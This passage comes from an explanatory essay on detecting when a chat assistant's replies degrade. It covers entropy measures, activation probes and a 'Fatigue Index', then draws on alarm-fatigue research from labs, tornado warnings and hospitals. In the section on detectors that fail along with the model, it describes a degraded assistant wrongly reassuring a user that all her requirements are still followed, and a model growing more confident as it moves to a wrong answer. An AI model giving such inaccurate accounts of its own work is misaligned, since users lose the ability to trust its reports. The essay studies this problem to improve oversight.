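*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example with a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. A small Qwen model answered D and gave that token a probability of almost 1, which suggests complete certainty. But five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five samples.

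Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant had written the euro formula five times and kept the dispute condition in two of them. The entropy would be 0.97 bits, a clear sign of trouble. If all five had dropped the condition, the entropy would be zero, because the method can only find errors that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues present it as a way to catch arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

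Many errors are the same each time a model answers a question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment with fifteen samples per question, in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that did not. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence.

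Agreement between samples can be especially misleading within a session, because all the samples start from the same conversation. If an earlier reply contains a mistake, each new sample can build on it, and the samples may agree for that reason. Generating one of the samples in a new session, from a consolidated list of the user's requests, would be more informative. A difference between the two answers would be direct evidence of degradation within the session, though the list might leave something out.

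The main drawback of comparing several sampled replies is the computation needed to generate them. Generating five samples takes roughly five times as much work as generating one, plus the work of comparing them. That is too much for every turn of a long session, but it might be reasonable before the assistant deletes files or sends payment reminders.

### Jumps in token entropy

Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, takes much less computation because the model calculates those probabilities anyway. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) averages it over each reply and compares the result with the previous reply's average. If the rise exceeds a threshold set for that model, the system rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt and sends it to a new session.

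They tested this on Laban and Hayashi's sharded tasks. With these automatic resets, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 across five kinds of task, compared with 51.4 without them and 79.2 when it received each task in full at once.

The resets can't explain all of that gain. GPT-4o triggered one about every 51 shards, and a question has about six shards, so at most 12 questions in 100 included a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a perfect answer, the average would have risen by only 12 points, about half the reported gain. Khalid and colleagues took the 51.4 from Laban and Hayashi instead of remeasuring it, so some other difference between the two experiments probably contributed.

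A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence that the timing of resets matters. In tool-use tasks, resetting when entropy jumped raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resetting at fixed intervals and 4.5 for resetting at random, and it used fewer resets. The test had only 50 questions per task. The study gives no AUROC, so it doesn't show how often a jump in entropy meant that something was wrong.

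In long fiction, the difference in entropy between good and bad text is small. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that passages with consistency errors had 12% higher entropy than the whole text in one comparison and 19% higher in another. Entropy could help decide where to check more closely, but many correct passages probably have entropy just as high. For questions about citations, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with lower entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones.

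### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate the chance that something is wrong. The most detailed study of probes as live detectors is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025). They wanted to catch made-up names, dates and citations as the model writes them. To get training examples, they had Claude search the web and mark which names, dates and citations in a model's answers had support.

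The simplest probe multiplies each activation from one late layer by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. It does this for every token, so an application could highlight a doubtful name as soon as it appears. On long factual answers by Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also makes small changes to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

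When the threshold was set so that the better probe wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine details, it caught 72% of the made-up ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for real products. When they used the probe to make a model decline doubtful questions, reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones. The labels are also imperfect, since in a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details.

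Newer probes work on more models and add almost no delay. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) covers 29 open models, with probes that score each token for the risk of hallucination. On one of the larger models, the probe slowed generation by less than 0.5% per token. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 over six benchmarks but ranged from 0.60 to 0.97, so a designer couldn't assume that a probe that works well on biographies would also work on spreadsheets.

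Probes don't always beat simpler signals. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared them with output confidence and found that confidence had the higher AUROC in every model above 410 million parameters. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Even in Obeso and colleagues' tests, token entropy narrowly beat the simple probe on short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 to 0.92, but did clearly worse on long ones. Unlike confidence in a finished answer, a probe can also give a signal before the model writes its first token.

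Probes can also improve calibration across turns. In the experiment where users argued with the model, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small network on its activations to predict how often answers at each turn were right. On the trivia questions, the calibration error on the second turn fell from 26.4 points to 2.3.

That result is less useful for warnings than it sounds, because a calibrated score need not separate good replies from bad ones. A detector that rates every answer at 60% is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers are right. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, also depends on this separation. It improved only from 22.2 to 20.0 over the whole conversation, on a scale where lower is better and a constant guess of 50% scores 25.

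None of these experiments tested whether a probe can detect when a reply has dropped an earlier requirement. Obeso and colleagues say their method doesn't target answers that contradict material the user supplied. The bookkeeper's formula contains no made-up name or date, so such a probe has no particular token to flag.

### The Fatigue Index

The Fatigue Index is the most direct attempt to measure degradation as it happens. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) builds the index from three measurements taken while a model writes. The term "fatigue" is only an analogy.

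- **Attention to the prompt** is the share of attention that the model's last layer gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt. Attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The penalty is 1 minus this share.
- **Representation drift** is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt. The penalty is this distance divided by a fixed cap, up to a maximum of 1.
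- **Entropy** is the spread of probabilities for the next token. Values from 3.8 to 5.0 carry no penalty. Below that band, the penalty is the shortfall divided by 3.8, and above it the penalty also grows, up to 1.

The index is a weighted sum of the three penalties:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty.

Suppose early in an answer the model gives 30% of its attention to the prompt, drift is at 20% of its cap, and entropy is 4.2. The index is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0, or 0.33. Later, attention falls to 5%, drift reaches 60% of its cap, and entropy drops to 1.9, half the lower limit of the band. The index rises to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.50, or about 0.71.

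The alert comes on at 0.50 and goes off at 0.40, so it would be on at this point and would stay on if the index fell back to 0.45. Using two thresholds in this way is called hysteresis. The alert switched on or off fewer than two times per output with two thresholds, compared with 19 to 21 times with one, a reduction of over 91% on all three datasets.

A steady alert isn't necessarily correct. The average index on these datasets was between 0.81 and 0.83, far above the level that switches the alert on, so the alert would be on for most of an ordinary output. Long inputs make this worse. In a test with 1,446 tokens of context, fewer than in the bookkeeper's session, attention to the prompt was close to zero throughout. The attention penalty alone then adds almost 0.40 to the index, and 0.40 is the level at which the alert switches off, so the alert could hardly ever switch off once it was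 on.

The index identifies repetitive text well. Marwah and colleagues ran their main tests on OPT-2.7B, a small open model, and counted the most repetitive quarter of its outputs on one dataset as failures. The index had an AUROC of 0.976. Entropy alone reached 0.954, so the index added little to it. Both measures also overlap with the failure they are supposed to predict, because repetitive text tends to have low entropy.

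Attention alone had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than guessing, which means that outputs with less attention to the prompt tended to be less repetitive. Attention still has the largest weight, on the grounds that it reflects how well a model follows instructions, but the experiment didn't measure that.

The index is also a weak early warning. Its correlation with repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86 over whole outputs, but only about 0.4 over the first 20 tokens. By the time the index is informative, the reader can probably see the repetition too.

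The study tested only small, open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on outputs of at most 120 tokens, or about 90 words. It didn't test conversations, and the index doesn't detect factual errors or missed instructions unless they show up as repetition. The index therefore detects repetition, a long-known failure, in short texts, and there is no evidence yet that it can track a modern assistant's reliability over a session.

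*Chatsparent*, which shows the index on a live gauge beside the chat, doesn't fill this gap. Its results table covers a single question, answered by Falcon-7B. Interventions such as inserting the prompt again or pausing for a self-check lowered the average index from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34, but the table doesn't show whether the answer improved. The demo also uses a different entropy band, from 1.5 to 3.0, so users couldn't compare its readings with those in the main study.

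### When the detector fails with the model

The hardest problem is that a degraded model may misjudge its own state. If the bookkeeper asks, "Are you still following all my requirements?", the model that wrote the faulty formula answers from the same context. If compaction has removed her instruction about disputed invoices, the assistant could check the formula carefully against the summary, find nothing missing, and wrongly reassure her.

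Telling the model that compaction has happened may help a little. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares the notices that two coding agents put at the start of a compacted session. Pi's notice explains only that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code's also warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. But if nothing in its context shows what is missing, the model still has little reason to look for it.

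A model's self-report can also be unreliable when no text has been lost. In the experiment where users argued with the model, the whole conversation was still in the context window, but the model sometimes became more confident as it moved to a wrong answer. A self-report can therefore be most reassuring when the user most needs a warning. Aviation has had a similar problem, with a cockpit warning that failed along with the sensors it depended on.

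A second model can help detect the drop, but not if it reads the same faulty summary as the first. It needs the user's original messages or other evidence that the first model's mistake couldn't have altered, such as the results of running the code. For the bookkeeper, a running list of requirements would work only if the application kept it outside the session and recorded each requirement correctly as she stated it, because every later check would miss any requirement left off the list.

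## What do false alarms cost?

A false alarm wastes the user's time on checking a reply that was fine. People who have checked several good replies for nothing may also respond more slowly to later warnings or stop responding to them. Every detector makes mistakes, so a designer has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more fault.

### When is a warning worth giving?

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a detector can tell bad replies from good ones and where the designer sets the threshold for a warning. Together, these determine how often the warning system is wrong.

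Suppose the detector puts the probability of degradation at *p*. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss the extra loss when a fault gets through without a warning. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA, because it wastes the user's time only if nothing is wrong. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Warning is therefore cheaper when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_FA,

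which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss).

If the bookkeeper needs one minute to reread a formula and nine minutes to repair a fault that gets through, the threshold for a warning is a fault probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

How much time a false alarm wastes depends on what the warning asks the user to do. If it tells her to gather all her requirements and start a new session, a false alarm might waste six minutes instead of one. If a miss still loses her nine minutes, the threshold for warning rises to 6 ÷ (6 + 9), or 0.40. Fairly weak evidence could therefore justify suggesting a quick check, but a designer should have much better evidence before suggesting a restart.

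The rule needs a calibrated probability, but many detectors produce only a score. It also assumes that the user acts on every warning and that each false alarm does as much harm as the last, which is often untrue.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if degraded turns are rare. Suppose 5% of turns are degraded, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the healthy turns. In 1,000 turns, it flags 45 of the 50 degraded turns and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, are correct. This hypothetical detector is better than the probe for made-up details in Obeso and colleagues' tests, which caught 72% at the same false-alarm rate.

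The table compares this detector with two alternatives, one in which 30% of turns are degraded and one in which the false-alarm rate is 1%. A false alarm always wastes one minute. A miss loses one minute in casual use, such as brainstorming names for a shop, and nine minutes in high-stakes use. The last two columns give the total time lost per 1,000 turns, first without warnings and then with them.

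| Degraded turns | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Casual use, minutes | High-stakes use, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% | 50 → 100 | 450 → 140 |
| 30% | 10% | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% | 300 → 100 | 2,700 → 340 |
| 5% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 5 | 83% | 50 → 14.5 | 450 → 54.5 |

The detector with 32% precision doubles the total time lost in casual use, so the user would be better off without its warnings. In high-stakes use, the same warnings cut the time lost by more than two thirds. The other two detectors save time in both settings.

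Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that low precision is common even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. If 5% of turns are degraded, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19 before any warning. The detector is nine times as likely to flag a degraded turn as a healthy one, so a warning raises the odds to 9 to 19, and most warnings are still false alarms.

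A designer can improve precision by running the detector only when faults are more likely, for instance after the user drops a suggestion. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% is harder, because a stricter threshold would also catch fewer faults. Keeping the 90% catch rate would take a better detector.

False alarms also add up over a session. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve healthy turns is 72% with a 10% false-alarm rate and 11% with a 1% rate. Most users of the detector with the 10% rate would therefore see a false alarm in their first conversation as long as the bookkeeper's.

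### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening people with painful electric shocks and then calling the shocks off. According to the magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. In one version, people had three minutes and a series of three warnings in which to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves acted as soon as the first warning began, which suggests that people decide quickly whether to take a warning seriously. The size of the effect may not carry over to a small notice under a chat reply, because the notice isn't frightening like the threat of a shock.

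People who doubt an alarm system may still respond to some of its alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. For example, if they expected 60% of alarms to be true, they responded to about 60% of all alarms. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

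Psychologists call this probability matching, and it can waste most of a warning system's value. Suppose the bookkeeper acts on 32% of the warnings from the detector with 32% precision, and can't tell in advance which ones are right. In 1,000 turns, she ignores about 31 of the 45 correct warnings. If each miss takes up nine minutes, she loses about 350 minutes in total, compared with 140 if she checked every warning and 450 if she had no warnings. She therefore gives up about two thirds of the time the warnings could have saved her.

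Users would do better to act on every warning, but designers can't count on that. Warnings that name the specific fault may help, because they are quicker to check and so give users less reason to skip some of them.

### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

In theory, false alarms should reduce only people's compliance with warnings, and misses should reduce only their reliance on the absence of a warning. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are separate in practice.

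In the experiment, 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no help, and the others had a voice alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both faulty alerts were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

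| Type of alert | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Mean response time, all failures | Mean response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students who received many false alarms took more than twice as long to respond to failures as students who had no alerts. They usually agreed with correct alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves. They also agreed with about a third of the false alerts.

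The false alarms reduced reliance too. When this alert was silent, the gauge was always fine, so the students could have concentrated on the joystick. But even during silent trials, they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect alert. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage trust more widely because people notice them at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends.

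Eye movements are consistent with this explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared the same four conditions while pilots flew a simulated drone. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, although the study had too little statistical power to be conclusive.

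Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their results support this for the alerts they tested, but the alert prone to false alarms went off in 72 of the 80 trials and the one prone to misses in only eight. Students with the second alert were therefore mostly doing the task unaided, and they did about as well as the group without an alert. They could also see the gauge, whereas a chat user may have no equivalent, because a formula with a missing condition looks much like a correct one.

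### How accurate does a warning system have to be?

A warning system can be so inaccurate that people do better without it. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon put the break-even point at about 70% accuracy. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) put it at around 75% and note that people may keep depending on a less accurate aid when they would do better to ignore it.

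Designers should judge chat warnings by their precision and the share of faults they catch, and compare users' results with and without them, rather than adopt 70% accuracy as a target. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the gauge failed in half the trials, so a detector couldn't score well by staying silent. But if only 5% of chat turns are degraded, a program that never warns is 95% accurate. The detector with 32% precision is right on 900 turns out of 1,000, well above the break-even point, yet it wastes users' time in casual use.

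### Evidence from tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a useful test outside the laboratory because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false, a precision of about 25%. The National Weather Service tracks the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false (1 minus precision). It differs from the false-alarm rate in the earlier examples, which is the share of healthy turns that trigger a warning.

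Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. This is strong evidence that false alarms matter where lives are at stake, but it is indirect, because casualty records don't show who ignored a warning.

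*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, a later survey by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, measured behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. In counties with a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. But people had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though most areas had a ratio above 50%. These ratings didn't predict what people did.

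It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people from acting on warnings without their noticing. People might learn from experience without being able to say how often the alarms were false, or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the true average for their counties was about 87%. The true ratio didn't predict whether they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, slightly more likely to have acted. Most respondents (57.9%) expected that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44.3%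 expected to be more critical of them.

This weakens the case for a cry-wolf effect, but it doesn't rule one out. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, and the average false-alarm ratio was very high, which left less room to see the effect of a low one. People may also act differently after a false alarm than they expect to. Residents below the Tolt Dam in Washington State have had eight false evacuation alarms in four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor has waited at the evacuation site and nobody came. But the director of the local senior centre told the magazine that the alarms had left her organisation better prepared.

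Random assignment avoids the problem of differences between counties. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran an online experiment in Britain with ten imaginary seasons. In each season, participants saw a forecast and decided how many of their 500 points to spend on protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some people got accurate probabilities and others got forecasts that produced too many false alarms or too many misses. Everyone got an accurate forecast for the tenth.

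People who had seen many false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. Their spending without a warning didn't change, whereas Dixon and colleagues' students also trusted the absence of a warning less. People who had experienced misses spent more both with and without a warning. These effects were small compared with that of the probability shown in the forecast. People spent more when the risk was 75% than when it was 60%, even if earlier forecasts had been poor.

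Together, the weather studies suggest a modest cry-wolf effect that varies with the setting. The effect could be stronger in an assistant. Nobody tells the public afterwards that a tornado warning was false, but a chat user can reread a short reply and see in seconds that the warning was wrong, perhaps several times in an hour. Those conditions are closer to the gauge experiment. People also have good reason to take a tornado warning seriously even when it is probably false, because their lives may depend on it, while few chat replies have such high stakes.

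### Is a miss worse than a false alarm?

Many people would rather have too many warnings than too few. A false alarm takes a minute of the bookkeeper's time, but if the system fails to warn of a real problem, clients who are contesting their bills may get payment reminders. For a single reply with consequences like these, they are right to prefer extra warnings, and the threshold rule fully accounts for this by setting a low threshold.

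A warning threshold applies to many replies, so a designer has to weigh the number of misses it prevents against the number of false alarms it adds. Suppose a lower threshold lets the detector catch 48 of the 50 degraded turns instead of 45, but doubles the false-alarm rate to 20%. It catches three more degraded turns and adds 95 false alarms, or about 32 for each extra catch. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed error in a drug dose might be that harmful, but not one in a shop name.

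False alarms also do harm if they make people ignore later warnings, since an ignored warning can be as harmful as a miss. The designer can include this harm in C_FA. If a false alarm wastes one minute, and weakening the user's response to later warnings is as bad as wasting two more, C_FA is 3. With a miss counted as nine minutes, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 0.25. The extra two minutes are a guess, and nobody has measured this effect for chat warnings.

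Weather forecasters have moved away from treating misses as the only serious error. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they had raised their threshold for tornado warnings, accepting more misses and less time to take cover in return for fewer false alarms. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his study with Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties about equally, so trading one for the other would gain nothing. Even when a false alarm leaves trust intact, people lose work and personal time while sheltering, which Cho and Kurdzo count in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*.

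If an assistant gives no warnings now, false alarms would be a new problem, while a miss would leave users roughly where they were, as long as they keep checking replies as before. This favours high precision as the default in casual use, with a lower threshold for warning before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending the reminders.

### When no warning comes

If users come to rely on the system to warn them, they may check less and end up worse off than with no warnings. Suppose the bookkeeper tests each formula on a few rows and catches six faults out of ten. She then gets a warning system that catches four out of ten, and stops testing unless it warns her. Even if she acts on every warning, six faults in ten now get through instead of four. The system's precision would still look excellent if it never gave a false alarm.

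*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes the same danger in other kinds of decision support, where an operator may fail to react to a hazard because the computer raised no alarm. Experience can correct this. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen many misses spent more on protection when there was no warning. But they found out after every season whether they had needed the protection. The bookkeeper may not learn that a formula was wrong until a client complains, if one ever does.

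There is little research on how people judge the risk of a tornado when no warning comes, although about a quarter of American tornadoes arrive unwarned. In *Tornadoes Without Warning*, Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026) studied a tornado that struck Knox County, Tennessee, in August 2023 without a tornado warning and displaced about 400 people. Residents had a tornado watch and several thunderstorm warnings to go by, whereas a chat user who gets no warning may have only the reply itself.

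How far users should trust silence depends on the stakes. With the detector that has 32% precision, 860 of every 1,000 turns pass without a warning, and five of those are degraded. The chance of a fault is therefore about 0.58% when no warning appears, down from 5% overall. If a check takes one minute and a miss loses nine, the user can skip the check. But if the bookkeeper would have to spend three hours apologizing for wrong reminders, the threshold for checking falls to 1 ÷ 181, or about 0.55%. She should then test every formula before she sends the reminders, even without a warning.

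## What has alarm fatigue in hospitals shown?

Hospital monitors sound so many needless alarms that staff answer some late, turn others off and occasionally miss one that matters. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue. Some units have cut their alarms by more than three quarters, mostly by changing settings, but there is little evidence yet that patients do better as a result.

### How many alarms need action?

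*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital that found an average of 350 alarms per bed per day, with 771 in one intensive care unit. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a safety alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reports that 85 to 99% of alarms need no clinical action. That range covers both false alarms and nuisance alerts.

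For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for the 31 days of March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

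Four nurses with doctorates then checked all 12,671 alarms that signalled any of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They examined all seven electrical traces that the bedside monitor records from the heart, although it displays only two. When they needed more evidence, they checked blood pressure, blood oxygen and the patient's medical record. For example, they judged an alarm for a stopped heart false if the blood pressure hadn't dropped at the same moment. Pairs of nurses rated 300 of the alarms twice and agreed on 95% of them.

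They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of all the alarms, so the figure is less typical than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. The rate also varied by alarm type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

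Many of the correct alarms needed no action either. The monitors gave 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those for one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Treatment guidelines recommend drugs only if the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 of the 168 episodes did. A perfect detector would still have sounded for the other 156. A better detector wouldn't prevent such nuisance alerts in a chat assistant either.

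### The deaths and the safety goal

Between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, 80 of which ended in death. The Commission describes the case of a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury. His heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, setting off alarms, but staff responded only an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

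The 80 deaths involved alarm problems of all kinds, not just alarm fatigue. In 36 of the 98 events, someone had wrongly turned off an alarm, but 30 events involved a missing or inadequate alarm system and 25 involved an alarm that staff couldn't hear everywhere. An event could have several causes. The true number of alarm-related deaths is probably much higher than 80, because most hospitals report such events voluntarily.

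The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal for hospitals in January 2014 and added firmer requirements in 2016. The current version, in its *National Performance Goals* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires hospitals to identify their most important alarms, taking into account whether each one is needed or just adds to the noise, and to have written rules on who may change an alarm's limits and who may switch it off. It does not set a maximum number of alarms.

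The goal, as first issued, didn't cover alerts in the software doctors use to order drugs, according to RT Magazine's *The Joint Commission Releases New National Patient Safety Goal*. Those alerts are the closest hospital equivalent to a notice in a chat window.

### Why monitors sound so often

Much alarm fatigue starts with the monitors' settings. In *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (2016), Jacques and Williams write that most hospitals accept the manufacturer's default limits for measures like heart rate and blood oxygen. But a hospital can also make its own defaults too sensitive. A San Francisco hospital changed the alert for accelerated ventricular rhythm, an abnormal heart rhythm, from the factory setting of a silent message to two beeps. Its monitors then sounded 4,361 times in a month for this rhythm. About 95% of these alarms were false, and the rhythm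 needs no treatment even when it is real.

An alarm limit that suits most patients can also be wrong for a particular patient. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute when the alarm's upper limit was 130. Over six days, the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour. More than 15,000 of these alarms were for the irregular rhythm, which staff already knew about. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the rhythm alarm to silent.

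Chat warnings with a single threshold for everyone would have the same problem. A novelist who keeps renaming characters and rewriting their pasts could repeatedly set off a contradiction detector. She would need a way to mark the changes as intended, much as the nurse could have adjusted the limit.

Sensors also cause false alarms, because dried-out electrodes and movement distort the signal. In one of Drew and colleagues' examples, six of the seven heart traces seemed to show ventricular tachycardia, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen didn't display the normal trace, so a nurse who looked only at that screen could have thought the alarm was real.

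Monitor alarms also compete for staff attention with alarms from other machines. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms during 40 hours in a coronary care unit, and 199 of them came from pumps, ventilators and other equipment. The Joint Commission lists poor integration between devices as a contributing factor in alarm-related events, and warns that different devices can sound alike.

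### Do nurses respond more slowly?

In laboratory experiments, frequent false alarms slow people's responses. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, looked for the same effect among 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They put cameras in patients' rooms. When a potentially serious alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window, and counted how many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

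| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model, and the raw figures for the ward are mixed. The median response was slightly faster after 80 or more such alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). But a quarter of the responses in the 80-or-more group took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the under-30 group. The effect on the ward therefore came from some very long delays in a group of only 58 alarms. The study was also too small to adjust for other differences, such as how ill the patients were or how much other work the nurses had.

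Some of the delay may be good judgement. Only 1% of the ward alarms in the study needed action, and nurses may be able to tell which ones are likely to matter. In a larger study that Bonafide led, published in 2017, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for deadly heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The delays put none of the 100 children at risk. "Their intuition was correct," Bonafide told HealthDay for *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?*

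Nurses seem to use the type of alarm and what they know about the patient to choose which alarms to answer. This is better than the probability matching that Bliss and colleagues saw in the laboratory, because people who ignore alarms at random miss important ones as often as trivial ones. Chat users could choose this way only if warnings named the specific fault.

### Ranking alarms by urgency

The international standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, has three priority levels, which should make this kind of choice easier. Manufacturers assign each alarm a level based on how bad the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon it could happen.

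| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" means that harm could develop before a person would usually have time to correct the problem by hand. "Prompt" means there is usually enough time, and "delayed" means there is even more. A high-priority alarm has a flashing red light, a medium-priority alarm has a yellow light that flashes more slowly, and a low-priority alarm has a steady yellow or cyan light. The standard also sets out sound patterns, with more pulses for more urgent alarms. Cockpit alerts are ranked by urgency too.

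The table does not account for how likely an alarm is to be right. In San Francisco, alarms for a stopped heart appropriately had the highest level on the monitors, but two thirds of them were false. The level also depends on what is at stake, which an assistant may not know.

Staff do seem to respond faster to urgent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, studied 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. A heavier load of alarms also slowed responses to urgent alarms less. It took another 128 alarms an hour to slow the response to high-severity alarms by one second, but only about five more to slow the response to low-severity alarms by as much.

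These results are encouraging for graded warnings, as long as designers keep the top level rare. But someone who quickly confirms an alarm just to stop an unpleasant noise, without examining the patient, would also score well on this measure.

### What has reduced alarms?

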